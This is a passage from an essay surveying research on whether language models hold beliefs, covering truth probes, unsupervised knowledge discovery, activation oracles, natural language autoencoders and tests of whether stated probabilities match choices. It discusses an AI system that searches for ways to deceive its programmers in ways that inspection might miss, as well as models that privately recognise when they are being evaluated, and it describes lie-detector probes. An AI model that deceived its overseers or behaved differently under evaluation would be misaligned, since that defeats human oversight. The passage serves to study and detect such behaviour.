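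Alex Flint tried to define knowledge physically and ran into other problems. His earlier attempt, which used mutual information, couldn't distinguish raw sensor data from a useful model built from it. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he considers defining knowledge by its effect on performance instead. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart has planned for a right turn, and someone swaps in a left turn at the last moment. The kart would take the turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects itself, would do no worse after the swap. Under this definition, only the first kart has gained knowledge of the track. But if a ship's crew drew an accurate map of a coastline and sank before anyone used it, the map wouldn't count as knowledge, which Flint finds hard to accept.

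Christiano avoids these problems by leaving the question of good reasons to E. Two programs might output the same numbers, one by careful calculation and the other because someone typed in a lucky guess. We would trust only the first, and dominance reflects this because it depends on what we know about how each program works. But deciding which methods deserve trust is much of what a theory of justified belief would do, so he has postponed that problem. He thinks a better definition would probably address justified belief directly.

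### Too many interpretations

Christiano says that the word "reasonable" is the least formal part of his definition. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how hard it is to remove this vagueness. The paper describes a person as a set of goals and a planner, which turns goals into actions and includes any irrational habits. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is compatible with any set of goals, given a suitable planner.

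Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't settle what her goals are. One very simple explanation is that her only goal is to do whatever she in fact does. Another is that a chess player who chooses good moves wants to lose, and always chooses the moves that serve this goal worst. This description is hardly any longer than saying that she wants to win and chooses good moves. They conclude that we need extra assumptions about what is reasonable, which we can't get from behaviour alone. A comment on Christiano's post applies this to beliefs, suggesting that we are really *prescribing* them.

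This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to find the one correct interpretation. Christiano can accept most of it, because he never wanted just one, and A can easily do better than the foolish interpretations. But his approach helps less when we need a single answer, such as whether DeepSeek-V3 was mistaken about the birthday. One procedure might ascribe a new false belief to the model in each run, and another might ascribe no belief at all. If both are reasonable, there may be nothing more to find out. Someone labelling examples to test a lie detector would still need some other reason to choose one procedure.

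### When the work happened earlier

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a system that searches for ways to deceive its programmers. A table that lists the system's output for every possible input would deceive them in the same way without searching. If we ascribe beliefs only by examining a system's internal reasoning, we will find none in the table and may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

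This is like Block's machine, but Hubinger thinks something similar could happen in practice. Training is a kind of search, and it could leave a network with the results of some reasoning but not the reasoning itself. His example is distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce what a more powerful system does.

Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that we should worry about the training process that produced it. This fits his definition, because we should trust the table's entries only as much as the process that chose them. But it makes checking harder, since, as Hubinger says, developers who could understand everything inside a finished network might still need to understand its training. The reply also ascribes the beliefs to the training process. If only a process that ended months ago ever believed that an output was false, it seems strange to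 say that the model is now lying.

A more innocent example comes from *Wittgenstein and ML*, which compares two networks that judge from photographs whether two children are siblings. Each photograph becomes a list of numbers. To keep things short, suppose each list has only two, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> for the first child and *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> for the second. Leaving out a constant, the first network calculates

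score = *a* *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *b* *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> + *c* *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *d* *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are weights, and a higher score means that the children are more likely to be siblings. Swapping the photographs has the same effect as swapping *b* and *c*. Being siblings is symmetric (if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's), so training should make *b* and *c* nearly equal. The second network stores only three weights and uses one of them in place of both *b* and *c*. Its score can't change when we swap the photographs, whatever it learns.

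If we judge by their outputs, both networks believe that being siblings is symmetric. *Wittgenstein and ML* calls this a free belief in the first network, which learned it, and a hinge belief in the second, whose architecture guarantees it. The term "hinge" comes from Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, where he says that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions staying fixed, like hinges.

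We can distinguish the two networks by asking what their outputs depend on. If the training examples had shown who was whose parent, the first network could have learned different values for *b* and *c*, but the second would have treated parenthood as symmetric too. The second network is therefore right about siblings in the same way that the program that always outputs "yes" is right about Fermat. But an engineer presumably chose the second design because being siblings is symmetric, and if we count that choice as part of the computation, the output does depend on that fact. Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to update on evidence would still exclude the second network without the engineer, since no photographs could make it stop treating the relation as symmetric.

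## Can a belief be read from a network's activations?

Most of the ascription procedures described so far start from a system's outputs. With a trained network, we can also record the activations and try to read beliefs from them directly. If this worked, we could check whether DeepSeek-V3 represented "Kalai was born on 3 July" as false in the same run in which it gave that date.

### How to train a probe

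The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. Levinstein and Herrmann explain how researchers train one. They collect sentences and label each one true or false. They then run each sentence through the language model and record the activations for one of the last tokens at a chosen layer. They choose a late token because earlier ones can't carry information about the rest of the sentence. The probe receives only these activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An algorithm adjusts the probe, but not the language model, until the probe gives numbers near 1 for the sentences labelled true and near 0 for the others.

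The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. We can picture *w* as a direction in the space of possible activations, and sentences further along it get higher scores. If true sentences lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call *w* a truth direction.

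A probe can do well on its training sentences by learning something particular to them, so it needs to be tested on new ones. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group", on six subjects. They trained a probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, which is a fairly strict test. The probe was right 71% of the time on average with activations from OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, and 83% with LLaMA 2 7B. When asked directly whether sentences were true, after a few worked examples, OPT was right only about 54% of the time. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the probe reached 62.5% on its own training sentences, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it wasn't simply memorising the sentences.

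The probe also scored a true sentence above a false one when the model's text probabilities ranked them the other way. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. The probe gave the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, scoring 64% at the best layer and 71% after the cut-off between true and false was adjusted. The labels may explain part of the drop. Three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

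Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and tested it on negated sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time on plain scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on the negated versions. Even after further training on the plain facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies, the probes reached only 53% to 60%.

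A weak probe would score about 50%, and so would any probe if the model had no view about the facts. A score of 37% is below chance, so the probe was probably reading something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, such as whether the words belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". So the probe had found something other than truth, and the result leaves open whether the model has beliefs about the earth.

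More negated sentences would help with that confusion but not with all the others. A probe could also predict the labels by detecting whether most people accept a sentence, or by detecting other properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list, such as "true and easily verified online" and "true and socially acceptable to assert".

Even a perfectly accurate probe might detect information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are correct, but the uncle buys shares based on his own opinions.

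### The search without labels

Labels are also unavailable for the questions on which we most want to read a model's beliefs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that needs no labels. They relied on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true, and hoped that few other properties inside a model would follow the same pattern.

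Their method starts with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question they make two texts, *x*<sup>+</sup>, which answers "Yes", and *x*<sup>−</sup>, which answers "No". They record the model's activations for both. The easiest difference for a probe to find would be the word "Yes" or "No" itself, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Then they train a linear probe to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

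[*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]² + min(*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is there because a probe could meet that requirement by answering 0.5 to everything.

| *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) | *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
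| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss is only 0.01 if the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", or the reverse, so it can't determine which end of the direction stands for truth. Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy, and suggested that conjunctions could in principle identify the right one.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe trained without labels on six language models and ten sets of questions, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy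 of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the model still had the right answers but gave them less often.

Truth is only one of many properties that flip between a sentence and its negation. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without a "not" and 0 for every sentence with one has a loss of 0, the best possible score, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. The property doesn't even have to concern negation. A probe also has a loss of 0 if it outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number.

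Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in general in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For any way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe sorts them that way and has the lowest possible loss. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, we can change any probe to give any answers we like without changing its loss. In the table, this amounts to moving from the first row to the second for some questions but not others.

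The probe's numbers aren't degrees of belief either, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the numbers towards 0 and 1, however unsure the model may be.

When Levinstein and Herrmann ran the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was very low, from 0.003 to 0.013, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. (Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because it is calculated using whichever of the two labellings does better.) At two of the three layers they tried, the probe's output averaged at least 0.97 for plain sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not they were true. The probe was detecting the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to hide. At the third layer, it was detecting something else unrelated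 to truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The proofs show that useless probes with a low loss exist, but training might still tend to find the useful ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and a set of film reviews. The probe normally learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Then they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead separated the reviews perfectly by the added word.

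In a less artificial version, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. Her opinion was randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their output depended little on the review.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried leaving Alice's opinion unstated. Her task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes gave her wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

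Probes trained with labels still worked well in these cases, so the activations still contained the relevant information about the reviews. The unlabelled probes predicted bananas and Alice very accurately because they had found the most prominent difference in the activations, which was no longer the one the researchers wanted. Simpler methods, which look for the direction along which the activations vary most, did much the same. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, describes its hidden assumption that once we have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference must be knowledge.

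The text says "Alice thinks it is positive" and later ends with either "positive" or "negative", so the probe might only have detected whether the two words matched. Farquhar and colleagues are careful not to conclude that it had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

Farquhar and colleagues expect other people's beliefs to remain a problem for probes meant to find a model's own. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. Those beliefs are roughly as consistent as anyone's, so requiring more consistency of a probe wouldn't rule them out. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably too many such sets of beliefs to go through one by one.

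### Do truth directions carry over?

Azaria and Mitchell give a simple example of how tracking truth can help a network predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows this effect in a network with a single layer. Each training text makes two claims, which are either both correct or both filled in at random. If the first claim is false, the second must be random, so the network should be much less confident about how the second claim ends. The network learned a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence accordingly.

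This gives some reason to expect truth directions in larger models. It also suggests that the direction may track something closer to the reliability of a text than to the truth of what it says.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi looked for truth directions at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They measured a probe's success by the chance that it scores a random true sentence higher than a random false one. This measure, called AUROC, is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one.

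In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In those layers, they behaved like detectors of whether a city and a country go together. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds of sentence correctly.

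The early layers seem to register that Paris and Australia don't match, and later layers incorporate the "not". This partly explains why earlier probes failed on negations, though Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, where negation should no longer have been a problem. They used an older model and a more flexible kind of probe, and either could explain why their probes still failed.

Poulis and colleagues then made the sentences harder. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. The results were worse for arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations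 with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

The failures on arithmetic are harder to interpret. A person who glances at that equation without working it out has no belief about whether it is correct, and the same may be true of a small model that does likewise. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell whether the models failed to do the sums or the probes failed to find the results. Larger models may also do better.

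Starting the prompt with "Is the following correct?" also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the direction for the same sentences without the question. With such a question, probes trained on one-step sums perfectly separated true from false statements about cities. A model may represent truth more uniformly when it has to judge a statement than when it only has to continue the text. If so, we should be careful about treating probe readings taken without a question as the model's beliefs.

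Poulis and colleagues report that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations on a sentence but less well to sets of general-knowledge questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false sentences of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. A direction that treats "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" may mark beliefs about the world, or it may only mark what is correct in the setting the text describes.

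The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then repeated it with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted *true* statements as lies because the user expected false ones. On this second set, a score of about 0.55 fits neither a probe that reads literal truth, which should have scored near 0, nor one that reads honesty in their sense, which should have scored near 1.

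The first set also depends on Ying and colleagues' assumption that the model's first answer is what it really believes. But a model might reasonably change its mind after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics, and then its new answer wouldn't be a lie. Smith and colleagues raised this same problem with labelling examples for lie detectors.

Ying and colleagues did find a direction that worked on every set, by training a single probe on all of them together. They conclude that models contain a full range of truth directions, from ones that work on all subjects to ones that work on just one. A probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of these, so its failure on another subject doesn't show that no shared direction exists. This is a fair objection to inferring from such failures that models have several separate notions of truth. But training on every set at once makes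 it easier to find *some* direction that fits them all. When Ying and colleagues changed a smaller model's activations along its general direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers, whereas changing them along most of the specific directions helped a little. The most general direction may therefore be one that observers can read but the model doesn't use.

Training after pretraining also affected how well the probes worked. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the cases of giving in to the user in the pretrained version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the finished chat model. A probe that works on one version of a model may need to be checked again after further training.

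### Putting activations into words

Researchers have to choose a sentence before they can test it with a truth probe. In the last few years they have also built tools that describe activations in ordinary language, which might reveal beliefs that nobody thought to test for.

One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gives the oracle a prompt in which recorded activations replace some of the words, followed by a question in English. The paper trains the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after, or what instructions the other model had received.

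*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask directly whether a model believed it was being tested, even if the model never said so. The researchers gave the oracle activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They also asked with the options reversed, in case the oracle tended to favour the last one, and compared how strongly it leaned towards each answer. This comparison leaves out the possibility that the model had no view.

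Oracles can also fail to mention a concept that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention a belief, that is therefore poor evidence that the belief is absent. The confidence an oracle expresses is also unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that it did not reflect signs of uncertainty in the oracle's own activations. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree.

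Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers and have to hope that the training carries over to questions about belief, where nobody knows the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers and uses two copies of the language model. One turns an activation (here, the whole list of numbers for one token) into a short text. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt numbers close to the originals, so the text has to carry as much of the information as possible.

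Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average activation, to 1, which is perfect. They first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary texts, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the text to be true or even to make sense to a person. To keep the text readable, they started from the summaries and penalised the first copy for drifting too far.

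Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and report cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was undergoing an evaluation. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts. The researchers are more cautious in their technical paper, where they accept that they can't check whether such readings are true, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs.

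The researchers check the descriptions of activations indirectly. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after someone rewrote the tests to be more realistic. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English prompts with replies in other languages. Finding these examples is good independent evidence that the descriptions had picked up something real. The researchers can also edit a description, rebuild the activation from the new text and see whether the model's output changes to match. This worked about half the time when they replaced a planned rhyme.

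The descriptions are often wrong in detail. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These patterns help someone looking for leads, but identifying a belief depends heavily on the details. The descriptions could have the same theme whether a model suspects it is being tested or is reading about tests.

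*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much the descriptions help a reader pick out the true account of a model from several candidates. Readers of the descriptions did somewhat better than readers of an activation oracle's answers about the same activation, though the two tools did about equally well on another task. The descriptions and the answers shared only a minority of their concepts. The paper also argues that readers can learn more from such tools than from the conversation itself only about things that aren't in the conversation, such as a secret the model learned in training.

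A tool might read from the activations only that a prompt looks artificial, and infer from how models usually react that this model suspects a test. It would then resemble Goldstein and Levinstein's imaginary probe, which works out the Othello board itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison between realistic and unrealistic tests doesn't rule this out, because more realistic prompts would make the model less likely to suspect a test and the tool less likely to report suspicion.

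### One state, many propositions

Chalmers calls the wider aim of this work propositional interpretability, which means explaining what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He challenges researchers to achieve thought logging, in which a program takes a complete record of a network's calculations and prints a running list of the network's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, then a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a degree of belief of 0.8.

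Probes only partly meet this standard. Researchers have to think of each proposition in advance and need a separate probe for it. Chalmers mentions a method by Feng and colleagues that goes somewhat further. One probe picks out names, another countries, and a third detects which name goes with which country, so together they can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without anyone having trained a probe for that sentence. The method works only for a few kinds of fact in small artificial worlds. Probes also reveal little about whether the network treats such a proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

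A complete log of a system's beliefs is impossible, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements that are active at the time, the most significant ones, or those that meet a chosen test.

A harder problem is that a single state can fit several different propositions. One example is the probe that might have been detecting either Alice's opinion or a match between two words. Looking at how the network uses the state can help, but Chalmers notes that theories of content based on use often leave many cases undetermined.

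On many philosophers' views, even complete knowledge of a network's inner workings wouldn't be enough to tell what it believes. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be internally identical to someone on Earth and still have beliefs about that liquid, not about water. If the same goes for networks, a thought log needs information about the network's surroundings and history as well as its activations. Chalmers replies that for most purposes we could log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" and lose very little.

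That works for water, but not for the birthday. Suppose a log of DeepSeek-V3's first run contained the judgement that Kalai was born on 3 July. The same activations might also fit "3 July is the kind of answer the user wants" or "a text like this would probably continue with 3 July", and all three lead to the same output. To choose between them, we would have to see what else the activations do, for example whether they also lead the model to give Kalai's star sign as Cancer.

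## Do a model's answers and choices fit a single degree of belief?

We can also test for a belief without looking inside the network. If DeepSeek-V3 answered "3 July" because it believed Kalai was born then, it should also accept a bet, at good odds, that his birthday is in July. Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' answers and choices fit together in this way. They chose questions with incomplete evidence, so the answers could show how strongly a model believed something, not just whether it did.

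### Sixteen answers about one patient

The questions came from three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, based on a profile from an American health survey with details such as age, smoking and salt intake. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two conditions of a social science experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average result than the second.

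Smolin and Wilder asked each model sixteen questions about each case, in separate prompts. Three asked for a probability, given as a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. With 500 cases in each of three domains, they asked each model 24,000 questions. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

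They then looked for a single hidden number, *z*, for each case that could account for all sixteen answers. If the model acts as though it has a degree of belief that this patient has kidney disease, *z* is that degree of belief. Anyone who worked out *z* from some of the answers should then be able to predict the others. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

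Here *a* = 1 means that the model chooses yes, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The constant α determines how readily the model chooses yes, and β determines how sharply its choices respond to *z*. Suppose α and β are such that the model is equally likely to choose either option when *z* is one third:

| *z* | Chance of yes if β = 1 | Chance of yes if β = 5 |
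|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 97% |

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that the chance of a yes always rises with *z*. Without a requirement like this, a good fit would mean very little. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can turn out in 8,192 ways, and if each decision could depend on *z* in any way, we could give every pattern its own value of *z* and so fit any of them. If each decision instead switches from no to yes at one point as *z* rises, the thirteen switching points allow at most fourteen patterns. The curves in the equation are less strict, but they make most other patterns improbable. The requirement also reflects what we mean by belief, since someone who becomes more confident that a patient is ill should become more willing to screen them. Wilder points out elsewhere that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

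Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. They predicted the thirteen decisions from the three judgements of likelihood, then the judgements from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. These models' choices became more likely as *z* rose, but only weakly, as in the β = 1 column, while the strongest models came close to switching at a single value of *z*.

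One number also seems to be enough. Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number for each case, which could have captured a separate influence on the decisions, but found no detectable improvement. More flexible curves didn't help either.

They left out every case in which a model failed to answer all sixteen questions in the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so some weaker models may look more orderly than they are.

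### The same choice in three forms

Twelve of the thirteen decisions form four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%. The second offers a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The third asks about screening again, but states that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

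These all call for the same choice from an agent that wants the best result on average. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 has an expected gain of

*z* · *r* − (1 − *z*) = *z*(*r* + 1) − 1

which is positive when *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, that is one third. The other sets use *r* = 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Suppose a model gives 60% as the probability of kidney disease but refuses the bet at 2 to 1. By its own figure, the bet would gain it 0.8 points on average, so the refusal is inconsistent with maximizing its expected points. Risk aversion could explain the refusal, but only if the model weighs losing one point more than one and a half times as heavily as winning two, which is a strong aversion for such small stakes. The matched prompts help to check this explanation because the first prompt doesn't mention gains or losses. If the model also declines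 to screen there, despite the instruction to screen at 33.3%, the cause is probably something other than risk aversion.

Weaker models often switched from no to yes at a higher value of *z* when the choice was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't decide whether this is risk aversion or a mistake. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared, and the switching points were close to the thresholds in the prompts. Smolin and Wilder think even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, but not necessarily in the form of probabilities. Similarly, a person can be good at telling which of two boxes is heavier but bad at estimating their weights in kilograms.

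If the three forms really draw on the same belief, what we learn from two of them should carry over to the third. To test this, Smolin and Wilder used one pair of constants for every form:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fitted the constants on two forms and predicted choices in the third, or fitted them on two domains and predicted choices in the remaining one, or did both at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Less capable models became much harder to predict than before. This is impressive because nobody had fitted the curves to, say, bets about werewolves before predicting them.

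Researchers will rarely want to ask sixteen questions to measure one degree of belief. For the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of an estimate based on all the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was considerably less predictive.

### Betting against a stated probability

Earlier experiments found much less consistency. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, such as an AI company's revenue reaching $100 billion in 2027. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the odds from a forecasting site and an imaginary $100 to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 when the site gives it 0.5 should bet that it will happen. Each model at most 79% of the time bet on the side its own probability favoured, and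 the GPT models mostly bet on the other side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they could work out which bet to make from a probability and the odds.

A model might reasonably change its estimate after seeing the market's odds, but this wouldn't explain the reversals. Someone who starts at 0.7 and moves part of the way towards the market's 0.5 still has reason to bet on yes, though with less money. Random variation would explain some of the reversals, because a model that gives 0.47 when the market is at 0.45 could easily give 0.43 in another run. But Pal and colleagues found that models also often bet against their own confident predictions.

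The bets were not random, though. Pal and colleagues ran the experiment with two goals, one more cautious than the other, and the sides a model chose under the two goals had a correlation of around 90%. The bets may reflect a steady belief that the stated probabilities measure badly. Pal and colleagues take this possibility seriously, along with the possibility that the models have no fixed confidence at all. A model could also bet consistently without any belief about the particular event, for example by always backing the outsider.

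Another experiment measured whether a model stuck to its answer after being told it was wrong. A score of 1 meant that the more confident the model was in an answer, the more often it stuck to it, without exception. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence contained useful information about whether they were right, but that they kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties and abstaining would have scored better. An interpretationist could attribute this to desire rather than belief, because a model may register its uncertainty and still be strongly disposed to answer. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, that disposition would appear as a large α, which makes a yes likely at almost any *z*. A similar disposition might explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three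 dates for Kalai's birthday.

Models can also act against their beliefs about their immediate surroundings. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small maze. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. Overall, letting it reason first reduced the mismatch between its moves and the beliefs decoded from its activations with probes, from 0.47 to 0.27 on the researchers' scale. This measure depends on an estimate of the model's preferences that predicted only 45% of moves in new positions, so some of the remaining mismatch may come from the measurement.

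### Knowing more than it reports

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated probabilities with its medical diagnoses without assuming anything about what the model wants. Suppose a model gives 30% as the probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients and then, in separate prompts, diagnoses heart disease in 40 of them. If 30% expresses everything the model believes about whether each patient is ill, the 40 should be ill about as often as the other 60, whatever the model's goals. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the other 60 are, the model's diagnoses contain information about the disease that its stated probability left out.

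Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of diagnosis, and all sixteen combinations failed this test. The failures were mostly small for the strongest models. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. They also checked whether models became more likely to choose the actions suited to illness as the stated probability rose, which is the same idea as a positive β, and only one of the sixteen combinations clearly failed.

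A model with a single degree of belief could still fail the first test if its reports were imprecise. Suppose its degree of belief is 0.4 for some of the 100 patients and 0.2 for the rest, but it reports 30% for all of them. Its choices will then differ between the two groups even though its reports don't. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test with *z*, which they had estimated from all sixteen answers, the strongest models' choices contained little information beyond *z*. This test was somewhat easier to pass, because the choices had helped to determine *z*. Still, the result suggests that the small failures in strong models come largely from imprecise reports rather than from the lack of an underlying degree of belief.

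### Do the beliefs fit each other?

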